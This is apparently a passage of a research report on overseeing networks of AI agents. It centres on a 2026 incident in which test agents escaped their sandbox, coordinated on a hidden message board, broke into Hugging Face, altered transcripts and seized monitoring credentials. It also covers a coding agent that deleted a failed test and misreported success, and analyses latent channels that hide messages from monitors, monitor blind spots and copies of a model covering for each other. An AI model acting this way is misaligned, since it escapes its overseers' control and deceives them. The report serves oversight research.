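The evidence that agents develop shorthand without encouragement is mixed. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), agents repeatedly described the same pictures to a partner. People who do this soon settle on labels such as "the batman", but the agents kept producing full descriptions, some longer than 30 tokens. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models formed conventions only after training that rewarded both successful communication and short messages. But messages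 from the Hugging Face incident include long strings of abbreviations and agent names that outsiders would struggle to read. Shorthand therefore seems to depend on the incentives and the setting, and training agents to keep messages short will probably produce more of it.

### Messages without words

A monitor can try to decode shorthand, but since 2025 several research groups have built systems in which agents exchange internal numbers instead of text. Latent reasoning similarly lets a single model reason without writing out its steps.

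A model writes a message one token at a time, reducing its hidden state, a long list of numbers, to a single token at each step. *Beyond tokens* (Yingzhuo Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works, estimates that a token can convey at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has raw capacity for over 40,000. Much of that capacity may be useless to the receiver, but the hidden state can include alternatives the sender considered and how uncertain the sender was.

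Some systems pass hidden states directly, while others pass embeddings, the numbers that represent words at a model's input. The largest messages are key-value (KV) caches, which store the results of everything the sender has processed. A receiver with the sender's cache can continue as if it had processed the same material.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built teams of agents that exchange internal states instead of text. In one team, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver take turns. The first three each feed their final-layer output back in as their next input, without choosing any words, and then pass their KV cache to the next agent. Only the solver writes text. Across nine benchmarks, these teams were at least four times as fast on average as teams that exchanged text, and generated 71–84% fewer tokens. Their accuracy was 2.8–4.6%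 higher.

The sender and receiver can be different models. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to translate one model's cache for another, including between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Exchanging caches was about 3–5% more accurate than exchanging text and 2.5 times as fast on average. With one pair of models, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, mostly because the sender had to write an 80-token analysis. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, and the sender wrote nothing. The method in *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained translator when the two models' caches have the same dimensions.

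A monitor on the four-agent team could read the solver's text but not the messages from the planner, the critic or the refiner. Zou and colleagues added a debug mode that converts the internal numbers into readable text, but this translation can leave out whatever influenced the next agent, just as a chain of thought can.

Even researchers with full access to the numbers find it hard to establish what a message did. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced messages with ones the sender had produced for a different problem. On one set of maths problems, the original messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points, and the replacements still raised it by 8.3. More than half of the benefit therefore didn't depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem, so an accurate translation of the message would not have explained that part.

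The incentive to use these channels varies. According to Liu's survey, sending internal numbers saves time only if:

time saved > set-up time + S/B + alignment time + injection time

Here S is the size of the message and B the speed of the connection. Alignment means converting the numbers into a form the receiver can use, and injection means loading them. Copies of one model on the same hardware gain the most, while different models at different companies may gain nothing. The incentive is therefore strongest inside a single developer's network, where the operator could otherwise read every message.

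Zou, Fu, Zhang and their co-authors tested only open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the gains could differ for frontier models. The survey recommends using text when people need to oversee the agents, or a hybrid in which a short readable message accompanies the numbers. A hybrid would need some guarantee that the message matches the numbers, because otherwise a monitor could approve the message while the receiving agent acted on different information in the numbers.

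### Does coordination put more on the record?

As long as agents coordinate in text, a monitor may see things in a network that it would not see from a single agent. An agent working alone can carry out a short plan without writing any of it down, but when it needs another agent's help, it has to send a message that a monitor can read. Delegation could therefore raise the share of bad runs that can succeed only if an agent writes something incriminating, even as models get better at working without a chain of thought.

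Two investigations support part of this argument, showing that written coordination can help people explain a failure afterwards. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues could trace who had assigned work to whom because the agents had written it down, often very explicitly, although agents had altered parts of some transcripts. In the sepsis study, a model worked out from the transcripts why the teams had failed. But neither investigation compares a network with a lone agent pursuing the same plan. The Hugging Face incident is also a case that came to light, and agents that coordinated more discreetly might never have been investigated.

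The argument also depends on what the agents have to tell each other. An agent that wants archives deleted has to name them, but it doesn't have to give its reasons. In the handoff experiments, agents usually passed on names and facts but often left out the conditions attached to them. Written messages should therefore reveal most when agents have to divide up a complicated project or persuade each other to take part, and least when one sends another a command.

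## What did the Hugging Face incident show about reading a large agent network?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not set up, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI kept the agents' chains of thought but wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitor on these tests. Outside investigators later read much of the record, so the incident is good evidence of what agents in a large network write down and how much a reader can learn from it.

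### What happened, and who noticed

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task requires an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone and without internet access. The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may be impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

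The agents soon worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks. But according to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

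An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training the research model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store, asking for a missing file | No reported alert |
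| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the software store | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, and decided they didn't need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent traffic knocked the store offline | Responders closed the known security gaps and rebuilt the store, which also wiped the board |
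| 7–8 July | Agents started a new board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 10 July | Agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet | No reported alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems | A security tool raised an alert. OpenAI began stopping the tests and discovered its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion |

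OpenAI learned of its agents' role nine days after they first got into Hugging Face, which had already shut them out by then. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July came from ordinary monitoring of networks and services, not from a system that reads agents' reasoning.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the May sighting and the 27 June alert among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Part of the failure was that the warning got lost between teams, much as the doubt about the retention list did in the archive case. One team had seen the board in May, and the on-call staff had identified it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

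OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security issue, and only later understood that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The distinction mattered in early July, when responders repaired the software store but restarted the tests with agents that still had the same reasons to misuse it. The agents had a new board running less than three days after the rebuild.

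### How much could a reader understand?

The agents' chains of thought were often explicit. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

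An operator could not have relied on the agents to report each other. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but no case in which one did.

The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning. A search for agents planning to disguise their chains of thought found none. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that it may reflect OpenAI's efforts to avoid training on chains of thought. The lack of disguise limits how far the incident applies to newer models. GPT-6 Astra has far more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and a network of models like Astra might leave much less for a monitor to find.

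Messages on the board were harder to follow. The first one on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". A reader can guess that an agent wanted help, but needs its transcript to learn why. The agent was asking for ideas because it had to exploit a flaw in a program that discarded the flawed code's output, so nothing "consumed" that output.

Other agents often seemed to understand messages like this immediately, although Wijk and colleagues thought they should have struggled too. Perhaps this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A monitor that reads only the messages lacks that shared background. The agents could leave out whatever the recipient already knew, which could make their messages obscure to outsiders even without an agreed code.

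The investigators first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' large projects, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The name usually referred to the second of two agents with the same task, which had inherited the first one's notes and gone on to direct hundreds of others. While active, this agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. A monitor that made the same mistake would have overlooked one of the most important agents in the network.

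About 1.05 million of the board's 1.2 million entries were fragments of files, mostly compressed archives that the agents had split up to share. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but inspected or ran far fewer. A monitor looking for suspicious wording would have found nothing to read in most of the fragments, although their volume was a sign that something was wrong.

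Detecting this misconduct was much easier than explaining it. One transcript could be enough to detect it, because many agents had written that they knew they were breaking the rules. In the archive case, no transcript contained an admission of wrongdoing. To explain how the Hugging Face network operated, however, the investigators needed almost all the transcripts. With about 285, they could describe how agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. With about 1,300, they could trace almost any message to its author and reconstruct how the agents' large projects developed.

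### Would a monitor have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims in its technical report that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor didn't cover these tests because OpenAI had concentrated on employees' use of its coding agents, not on research workloads. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity, because they would have prevented it from measuring what the models could do. But a monitor that only reads and sends alerts needn't interfere with that measurement, so OpenAI could have run one.

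The timing supports OpenAI's claim. Agents made their first post on a new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July, and first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server more than 60 hours later, at 04:38 on 11 July. To give a full day's warning, the monitor would have needed to raise an alert within about the first 36 hours. By then it would have had plenty to read, including 1,188 messages that 53 agents posted on the main board within three hours of the first request for help there.

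The monitor also needed to catch only one of those agents. If it has a probability r of catching each agent, and its successes and failures are independent, the chance that it catches at least one of n agents is:

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With a recall of 5% and 53 agents, P is about 93%. The real chance would be lower, because most of the agents were copies of one model, and a monitor that misreads one copy may well misread the others. Even so, a large network that misbehaves openly gives a monitor many opportunities to catch it.

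Another safeguard, in which a model reviews an agent's riskier commands before they run, provides some indirect support. In preliminary tests on a set of transcripts from the incident, OpenAI found that this safeguard would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. That suggests a model can recognise the behaviour, but it doesn't show when the chain-of-thought monitor would have first paged someone.

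The main reason for caution is hindsight. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved, for use in retrospective reviews of transcripts. If the deployed monitor also includes these improvements, OpenAI was judging it on the same incident it had learned from. The result would then be weak evidence about the monitor OpenAI had in early July, or about how the new one would handle a different kind of incident.

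OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for the claim. The omission matters more than usual because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so even an honest agent's reasoning is full of exploits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them were behaving properly, a 0.5% false positive rate would have produced 100 false alarms, and the real alarm might have been mixed in with them.

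Responders might not have stopped the agents even if they had received an accurate alert. On 27 June, they had correctly identified a message board and still let the test continue. An alert that quoted the agents' reasoning might have worried them more, but there is no way to test that now.

OpenAI could test the rest by running both its early July monitor and its current one over the incident transcripts, mixed with a large sample of honest ExploitGym runs. It could then publish when each monitor first raised a correct alert and how many false alarms came before it. No outsider has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards and didn't see its technical report before publication.

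Until someone does such a test, it is reasonable to believe that a monitor would have detected the activity early, because the agents wrote so much and so openly. It is much less certain that the monitor would have prevented the breach.

### How the investigators read the record

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They accepted no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long, and the board's 1.2 million entries. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

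Three people couldn't read all that, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The work went roughly as follows:

1. The model went through the full set of transcripts 12 times, looking each time for one kind of behaviour, such as joining the attack, helping other agents or deceiving people. It picked out relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. AI analysts, which were agents running the same model, read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others. They looked up the context and wrote reports.
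3. The investigators read selected messages and passages of transcripts, and tried to check the analysts' findings against them.

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages about the transcripts, and reading those pages replaced reading the transcripts as the bottleneck. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis from several of the searches, including those on large joint projects and team structures.

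#### Was the record complete?

The investigators first worked with transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each to its author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the selected transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

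OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, based on a simple search for every ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the main board between 7 and 13 July. When the investigators repeated the test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because some ended early or had gaps.

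Comparing messages with transcripts is a useful check for any investigation of a network, because they are separate records of the same events and each can reveal gaps in the other. The check can't detect conversations that took place elsewhere, and the agents did use other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the software store. Scans of the transcripts suggested that only a small minority of the relevant communication took place outside the store.

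The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, which investigators need to work out who influenced whom. Wijk and colleagues estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from the known times around them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the test overrepresented stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Recording the time of every action would have made these estimates unnecessary.

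About 7% of the transcripts had another defect: agents had altered them in places, apparently as small experiments.

#### Errors and biases of the AI analysts

Some of the analysts' mistakes were simple but took time to notice. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI analyst failed to explain that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

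This bias could make a monitor worse in a network than with a single agent, because agents in a network constantly give each other permission. A monitor that accepts such permission as an excuse will clear the group misconduct it is supposed to catch. The investigators also worried that the analysts' choice of anecdotes exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so the bias could distort the findings in more than one direction.

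Some of the attackers had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that their analysts had lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed a lie. Using a different developer's model for part of the work would have been a partial check.

Some of the findings about motives depend on this analysis. An AI analyst recorded that 97 of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to examine those classifications in detail. It seems safe to conclude that most of them did want this, because so many agents discussed the scorer openly, but the exact count is unreliable. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors, but that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

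#### Limits on scope and access

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents for the independent investigation to address. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This period excluded the message boards that had appeared during training in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's handling of the warnings was also out of scope, so the investigation covers what the agents did much better than why nobody stopped them.

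The investigators couldn't question the research model that drove the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each set of data. But OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps, and raised their limit on model use tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private version. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

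Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's technical report contained essentially no verbatim model reasoning. The criticism is fair, although OpenAI included some short excerpts in the accompanying blog post. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the new details of the incident. For judging monitoring, the most damaging limit is that no independent party examined the missed warnings or the claim about the monitor.

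### Which conditions for workable monitoring held?

OpenAI had recorded most of what the agents wrote. The gaps in the record made the later investigation harder, but they would have mattered less to a live monitor, which can read each passage as an agent writes it.

The agents' reasoning was also informative, though the incident doesn't show exactly how much it revealed beyond their actions. It probably helped most at the start, when an agent leaving a small entry in a software store could look like a harmless glitch, but its reasoning showed that it was trying to contact other agents. Once the attack began, the actions alone were incriminating, and Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without seeing any of the agents' reasoning. Running CoT-only, action-only and full-context monitors over the same transcripts would show how much earlier the reasoning could have exposed the agents.

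Monitoring clearly failed on coverage, because no chain-of-thought monitor was reading these runs. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this kind of monitoring offers little practical protection, since being able to detect misconduct in one transcript is different from raising alerts across millions. The distinction is right, but the conclusion goes too far, because an incident in which the monitor was switched off can't show that monitoring fails at scale.

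OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has access to tools. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reported METR's October estimate that 99.2% of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agent traffic, which went through OpenAI's Responses API and came from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty. Coverage was therefore highest in coding, where OpenAI had already concentrated its monitoring before the incident. Averages can also hide a serious gap. The July agents were all working on one benchmark, so all of them could have fallen within the unmonitored share.

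The last condition, that an alert leads to action in time, failed before the attack started. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't conclusively show that an alert is false within 30 minutes of being paged. Under that rule, staff should have paused the test after the alert of 27 June, because responders had confirmed the activity was real.

On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping the tests. That would have been fast enough with a day's warning, but much too slow if the alert had come when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. They went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. During OpenAI's response, agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. An operator therefore has to keep the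 monitor and the controls for stopping a run out of the agents' reach.

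## Who can read this much text, and how quickly?

If each of the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident held a million tokens, one person would need about 32 working years to read them. At about 0.75 English words per token, the transcripts would total 975 million words, which would take 65,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A working year has about 2,000 hours. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the reading to AI analysts.

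Everyday monitoring involves shorter transcripts but far more of them. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs in five months, each with a 10,000-token transcript. A person could read one in half an hour, so the company would need about 6,000 full-time readers to keep up.

Language models therefore have to do nearly all the reading, and people see only what the models pass on. An operator can run thousands of monitors at once, but it can't expand its security staff the same way. The staff's workload depends mainly on how many false alarms the monitors raise.

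### Rare misconduct and false alarms

If 100 of those 10 million runs are seriously bad, a monitor with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 90 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless runs. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At 15 minutes per alert, staff would need about 2,500 hours to review them all.

The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

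Here π is the share of runs that are bad, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. For half the alerts to be real in this example, F would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million harmless runs.

A second review stage is an easier way to reduce how much people have to read. A slower, stronger monitor rereads only the runs the first monitor flagged, and people see only the runs both flag.

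| Set-up | Bad runs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage: 90% recall, 0.1% false positives | 90 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| The same, then a second stage with 90% recall and 1% false positives | 81 | 100 | 45 |
| The same, but the second stage has 10% false positives | 81 | 1,000 | 270 |
| First stage with 99% recall and 1% false positives, second with 95% and 1% | 94 | 1,000 | 270 |

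In the second row, the extra stage removes 99% of the false alarms but also discards nine real cases. It rereads only about 0.1% of all runs, so it could use 100 times as much computing power on each and add about 10% to the computing power used for monitoring.

The third row is probably more realistic than the second. One monitor has already flagged the harmless runs that reach the second stage, and the next may well flag some of them too, such as a legitimate security test full of exploits. The last row shows why a sensitive first stage makes sense. Later stages can remove its false alarms, but they never receive the runs it cleared. The second stage then has to reread 100,000 runs instead of 10,000.

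A false positive rate of 0.1% may also be optimistic. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested models as auditors on transcripts labelled by METR's human reviewers. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to score well on a task) and about 80% of the sandbagging. Over 10 million runs, that rate would produce 500,000 false alarms. Two other models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, so an operator also has to check that its monitor returns a verdict.

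Hall and Thompson concluded that the auditors they tested didn't seem feasible where an operator must catch nearly every case, but that they were extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An operator that knows a monitor's error rates can correct for them. If s is the share of runs the monitor flags, then:

π = (s − F) / (R − F)

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 6.5% of runs, researchers can estimate that about 2% are bad without knowing which ones. This estimate doesn't work for very rare misconduct. If one run in 100,000 were bad, the auditor would flag 5.00075% of runs, compared with 5% if none were bad, and nobody knows a monitor's false positive rate precisely enough to detect that difference.

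Some misconduct is common enough to measure this way. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe monitor evasion and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2% of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. If 2% of the 10 million runs involved misconduct, the single-stage monitor would raise about 180,000 real alerts and 10,000 false ones. Staff would have far more real cases than they could investigate.

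### What OpenAI's monitor found

According to figures OpenAI published in March 2026, a monitor built with GPT-5.4 Thinking had read the full context of tens of millions of internal coding agent runs in five months (IT Brief UK, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026). About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest severity level.

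A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate. But the number depends partly on where the operator sets the threshold. If the total was 20 million runs, about one in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, making these alerts 400 times rarer than either kind of misconduct in Zhang's study. The comparison shows that a low number of alerts is weak evidence of good behaviour, though not that OpenAI's monitor missed anything, since the agents and the definitions of misconduct differ.

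OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure how many bad runs the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The monitor flagged every case that employees reported independently, as well as some that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Matching these reports is an easy test, because employees mostly report visible failures. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI acknowledged that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

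The alerts helped OpenAI fix problems. In one case, an agent tried several ways around an access restriction before it complied. OpenAI found that the wording of its own prompt had encouraged this. Revising the wording made similar incidents less frequent but didn't eliminate them.

Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly because it came from custom or local set-ups. Even a share that small can matter, because 0.1% of 20 million runs is 20,000, and about 1,200 agents caused the Hugging Face incident. The 0.1% figure also excludes research workloads.

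### From misconduct to a halt

The March system reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. If an agent had done damage ten minutes into an eight-hour run, the alert could have come about eight hours later. OpenAI said a shorter delay would make the system more useful for security, and that it might eventually be able to check actions before agents took them.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a new target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system connects to every research workload that runs a model, and it stops the models'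 output if it goes down.

Together, these steps take about an hour, compared with the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to begin stopping the tests on 19 July. But the times for the first two are targets, and the hour starts only when the monitoring system flags something, which could be an agent's eleventh suspicious step if the system missed the first ten.

A network of agents can also do a lot in an hour. If 1,200 agents each write 50 tokens a second, they produce 216 million tokens in an hour. Each can write another 1,750 tokens in the final 35 seconds, enough for several commands. A response within an hour might have contained the Hugging Face intrusion, since the agents needed many hours to spread through the company's systems, but it would come too late to stop an agent that can delete a database with one command.

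Some responses can therefore happen without a person. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI now halts a training job automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. That rule is easy to automate because training jobs have no legitimate reason to be online. Judgements about what an agent's reasoning reveals are much harder to automate. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, a monitor that could halt runs by itself would stop about 10,000 of every 10 million harmless runs.

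### Do monitors get worse on long transcripts?

Some AI monitors get worse as the text they read gets longer, and short tests don't reveal which ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven models as monitors on simulated agent runs of up to 64 turns, with the relevant detail placed halfway through. Between 2-turn and 64-turn runs, the scores of Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B fell by up to 39 percentage points, from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The other five models held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Scores on short runs didn't predict which models would decline, and the average across all seven showed a smooth decline that matched none of them.

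In the test that produced these results, the monitors had the information they needed to reach the right verdict. Without it, they did just as badly on short runs as on long ones. An operator whose monitor fails on long runs therefore needs to check whether it had the necessary information.

Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B are older open-weight models, and frontier models may do better. But 64 turns is short for an agent, and many of the Hugging Face transcripts were millions of tokens long. An operator has to test its monitor on transcripts as long as those its agents produce.

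Splitting a long transcript into pieces avoids the problem but creates more false alarms, because each piece is another chance for a mistake. With a false positive rate of 0.1% per piece and independent errors, a monitor that reads each transcript in 100 pieces would flag about 9.5% of harmless transcripts. It could also miss misconduct that is clear only when two distant pieces are read together. In the billing run, for example, one piece might contain the decision to hard-code the dates, and another the message telling the user that leap years now work.

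### What the reading costs

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring a run added roughly 20% to the computing power it used, though the figure varies substantially between workloads. OpenAI didn't disclose what share of its total computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes. If the share were half, monitoring would add about 10% to the total.

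The cost stays this low because most activity gets only a cheap check. Activation probes are classifiers that check a model's internal numbers for warning signs at every token it writes. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. By October, the system had four automated layers that ran before people responded. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation.

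For a system with three layers, the average cost of monitoring a run is:

C = c₀ + a₁c₁ + a₂c₂

Here c₀ is the cost of the probes, c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the later layers, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of runs that reach them. Suppose the probes cost 1% as much as the run itself, a reviewer costs 50% and reads one run in five, and an investigator costs 500% and examines one run in 100. Monitoring then costs 1% + 10% + 5%, or 16%, as much as the runs themselves. Most of that cost depends on how many runs look suspicious, so a cybersecurity benchmark could be much more expensive to monitor than ordinary programming.

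Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed similar systems, in which probes run first and a language model reviews what they flag. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that both systems focus on people misusing a model, for instance to develop weapons or attack computer systems. Their results therefore don't show how well probes catch a model that misbehaves on its own initiative.

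If a chain-of-thought monitor reads only the runs that a probe flags, an agent could state its plan in plain English and the monitor would never read it if the probe didn't react. The recall of the whole system can't be higher than that of its first layer. An operator can look for missed cases by sending a random sample of unflagged runs to the later layers, but if one run in 100,000 is bad, a sample of 100,000 will contain only about one.

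### Can a model monitor copies of itself?

A developer's most capable model is usually its best monitor. If the same model also powers the agents, it has to monitor copies of itself. It might deliberately let their misconduct pass, or it might fail to notice their mistakes because it is prone to the same ones.

Shared blind spots also make a second review less useful. If two monitors each miss 10% of bad runs and their errors are independent, both miss only 1%. If they always make the same mistakes, both miss the same 10% and the second review catches nothing more. Copies of one model probably fall in between. The Hugging Face investigators ran this risk too, since their AI analysts used the same model as some of the attackers.

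Hall and Thompson have only begun to study the related question of whether a model judges other models from the same company more leniently. A developer could test this by giving several monitors the same labelled transcripts, some from each monitor's own model and some from other models, and comparing how many bad runs each monitor misses.

Adding a monitor from another developer, or an older model, should make the monitors' errors less alike. OpenAI already uses several monitors, including older models, on its internal coding traffic. But a weaker monitor misses more, so it is more useful alongside the strongest monitor than in place of it.

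### How well do people oversee agents?

People still have to decide what to do about the alerts, and research on how they oversee agents is only mildly encouraging. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Of the four kinds of oversight the developers used, only real-time monitoring involved watching the agent while it acted. The others were setting limits before it started, planning the work with it and reviewing the results afterwards.

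The developers chose efficient oversight over perfect oversight. For example, agents' code was difficult to review, so some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. That shortcut would have failed in the billing run, where every test passed. The developers used agents heavily and worked in well-resourced organisations, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to find oversight harder.

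A more readable record helps less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, people worked with the agent on three tasks, such as ordering a pizza or comparing the prices of aquarium tickets. The researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, though the agent had added only two.

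The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary organised around what the task required. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A readable chain of thought could reassure a reviewer in the same way.

The third study tested a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers measured its effects with Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People found errors faster (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly improved (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so the true effect on accuracy could be somewhat larger or zero.

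Trained security staff may do better than people checking a pizza order. Still, the increase in confidence matters because OpenAI's 30-minute rule only helps when a responder is in doubt, and a confident responder can be wrong.

### What grows faster than the number of agents?

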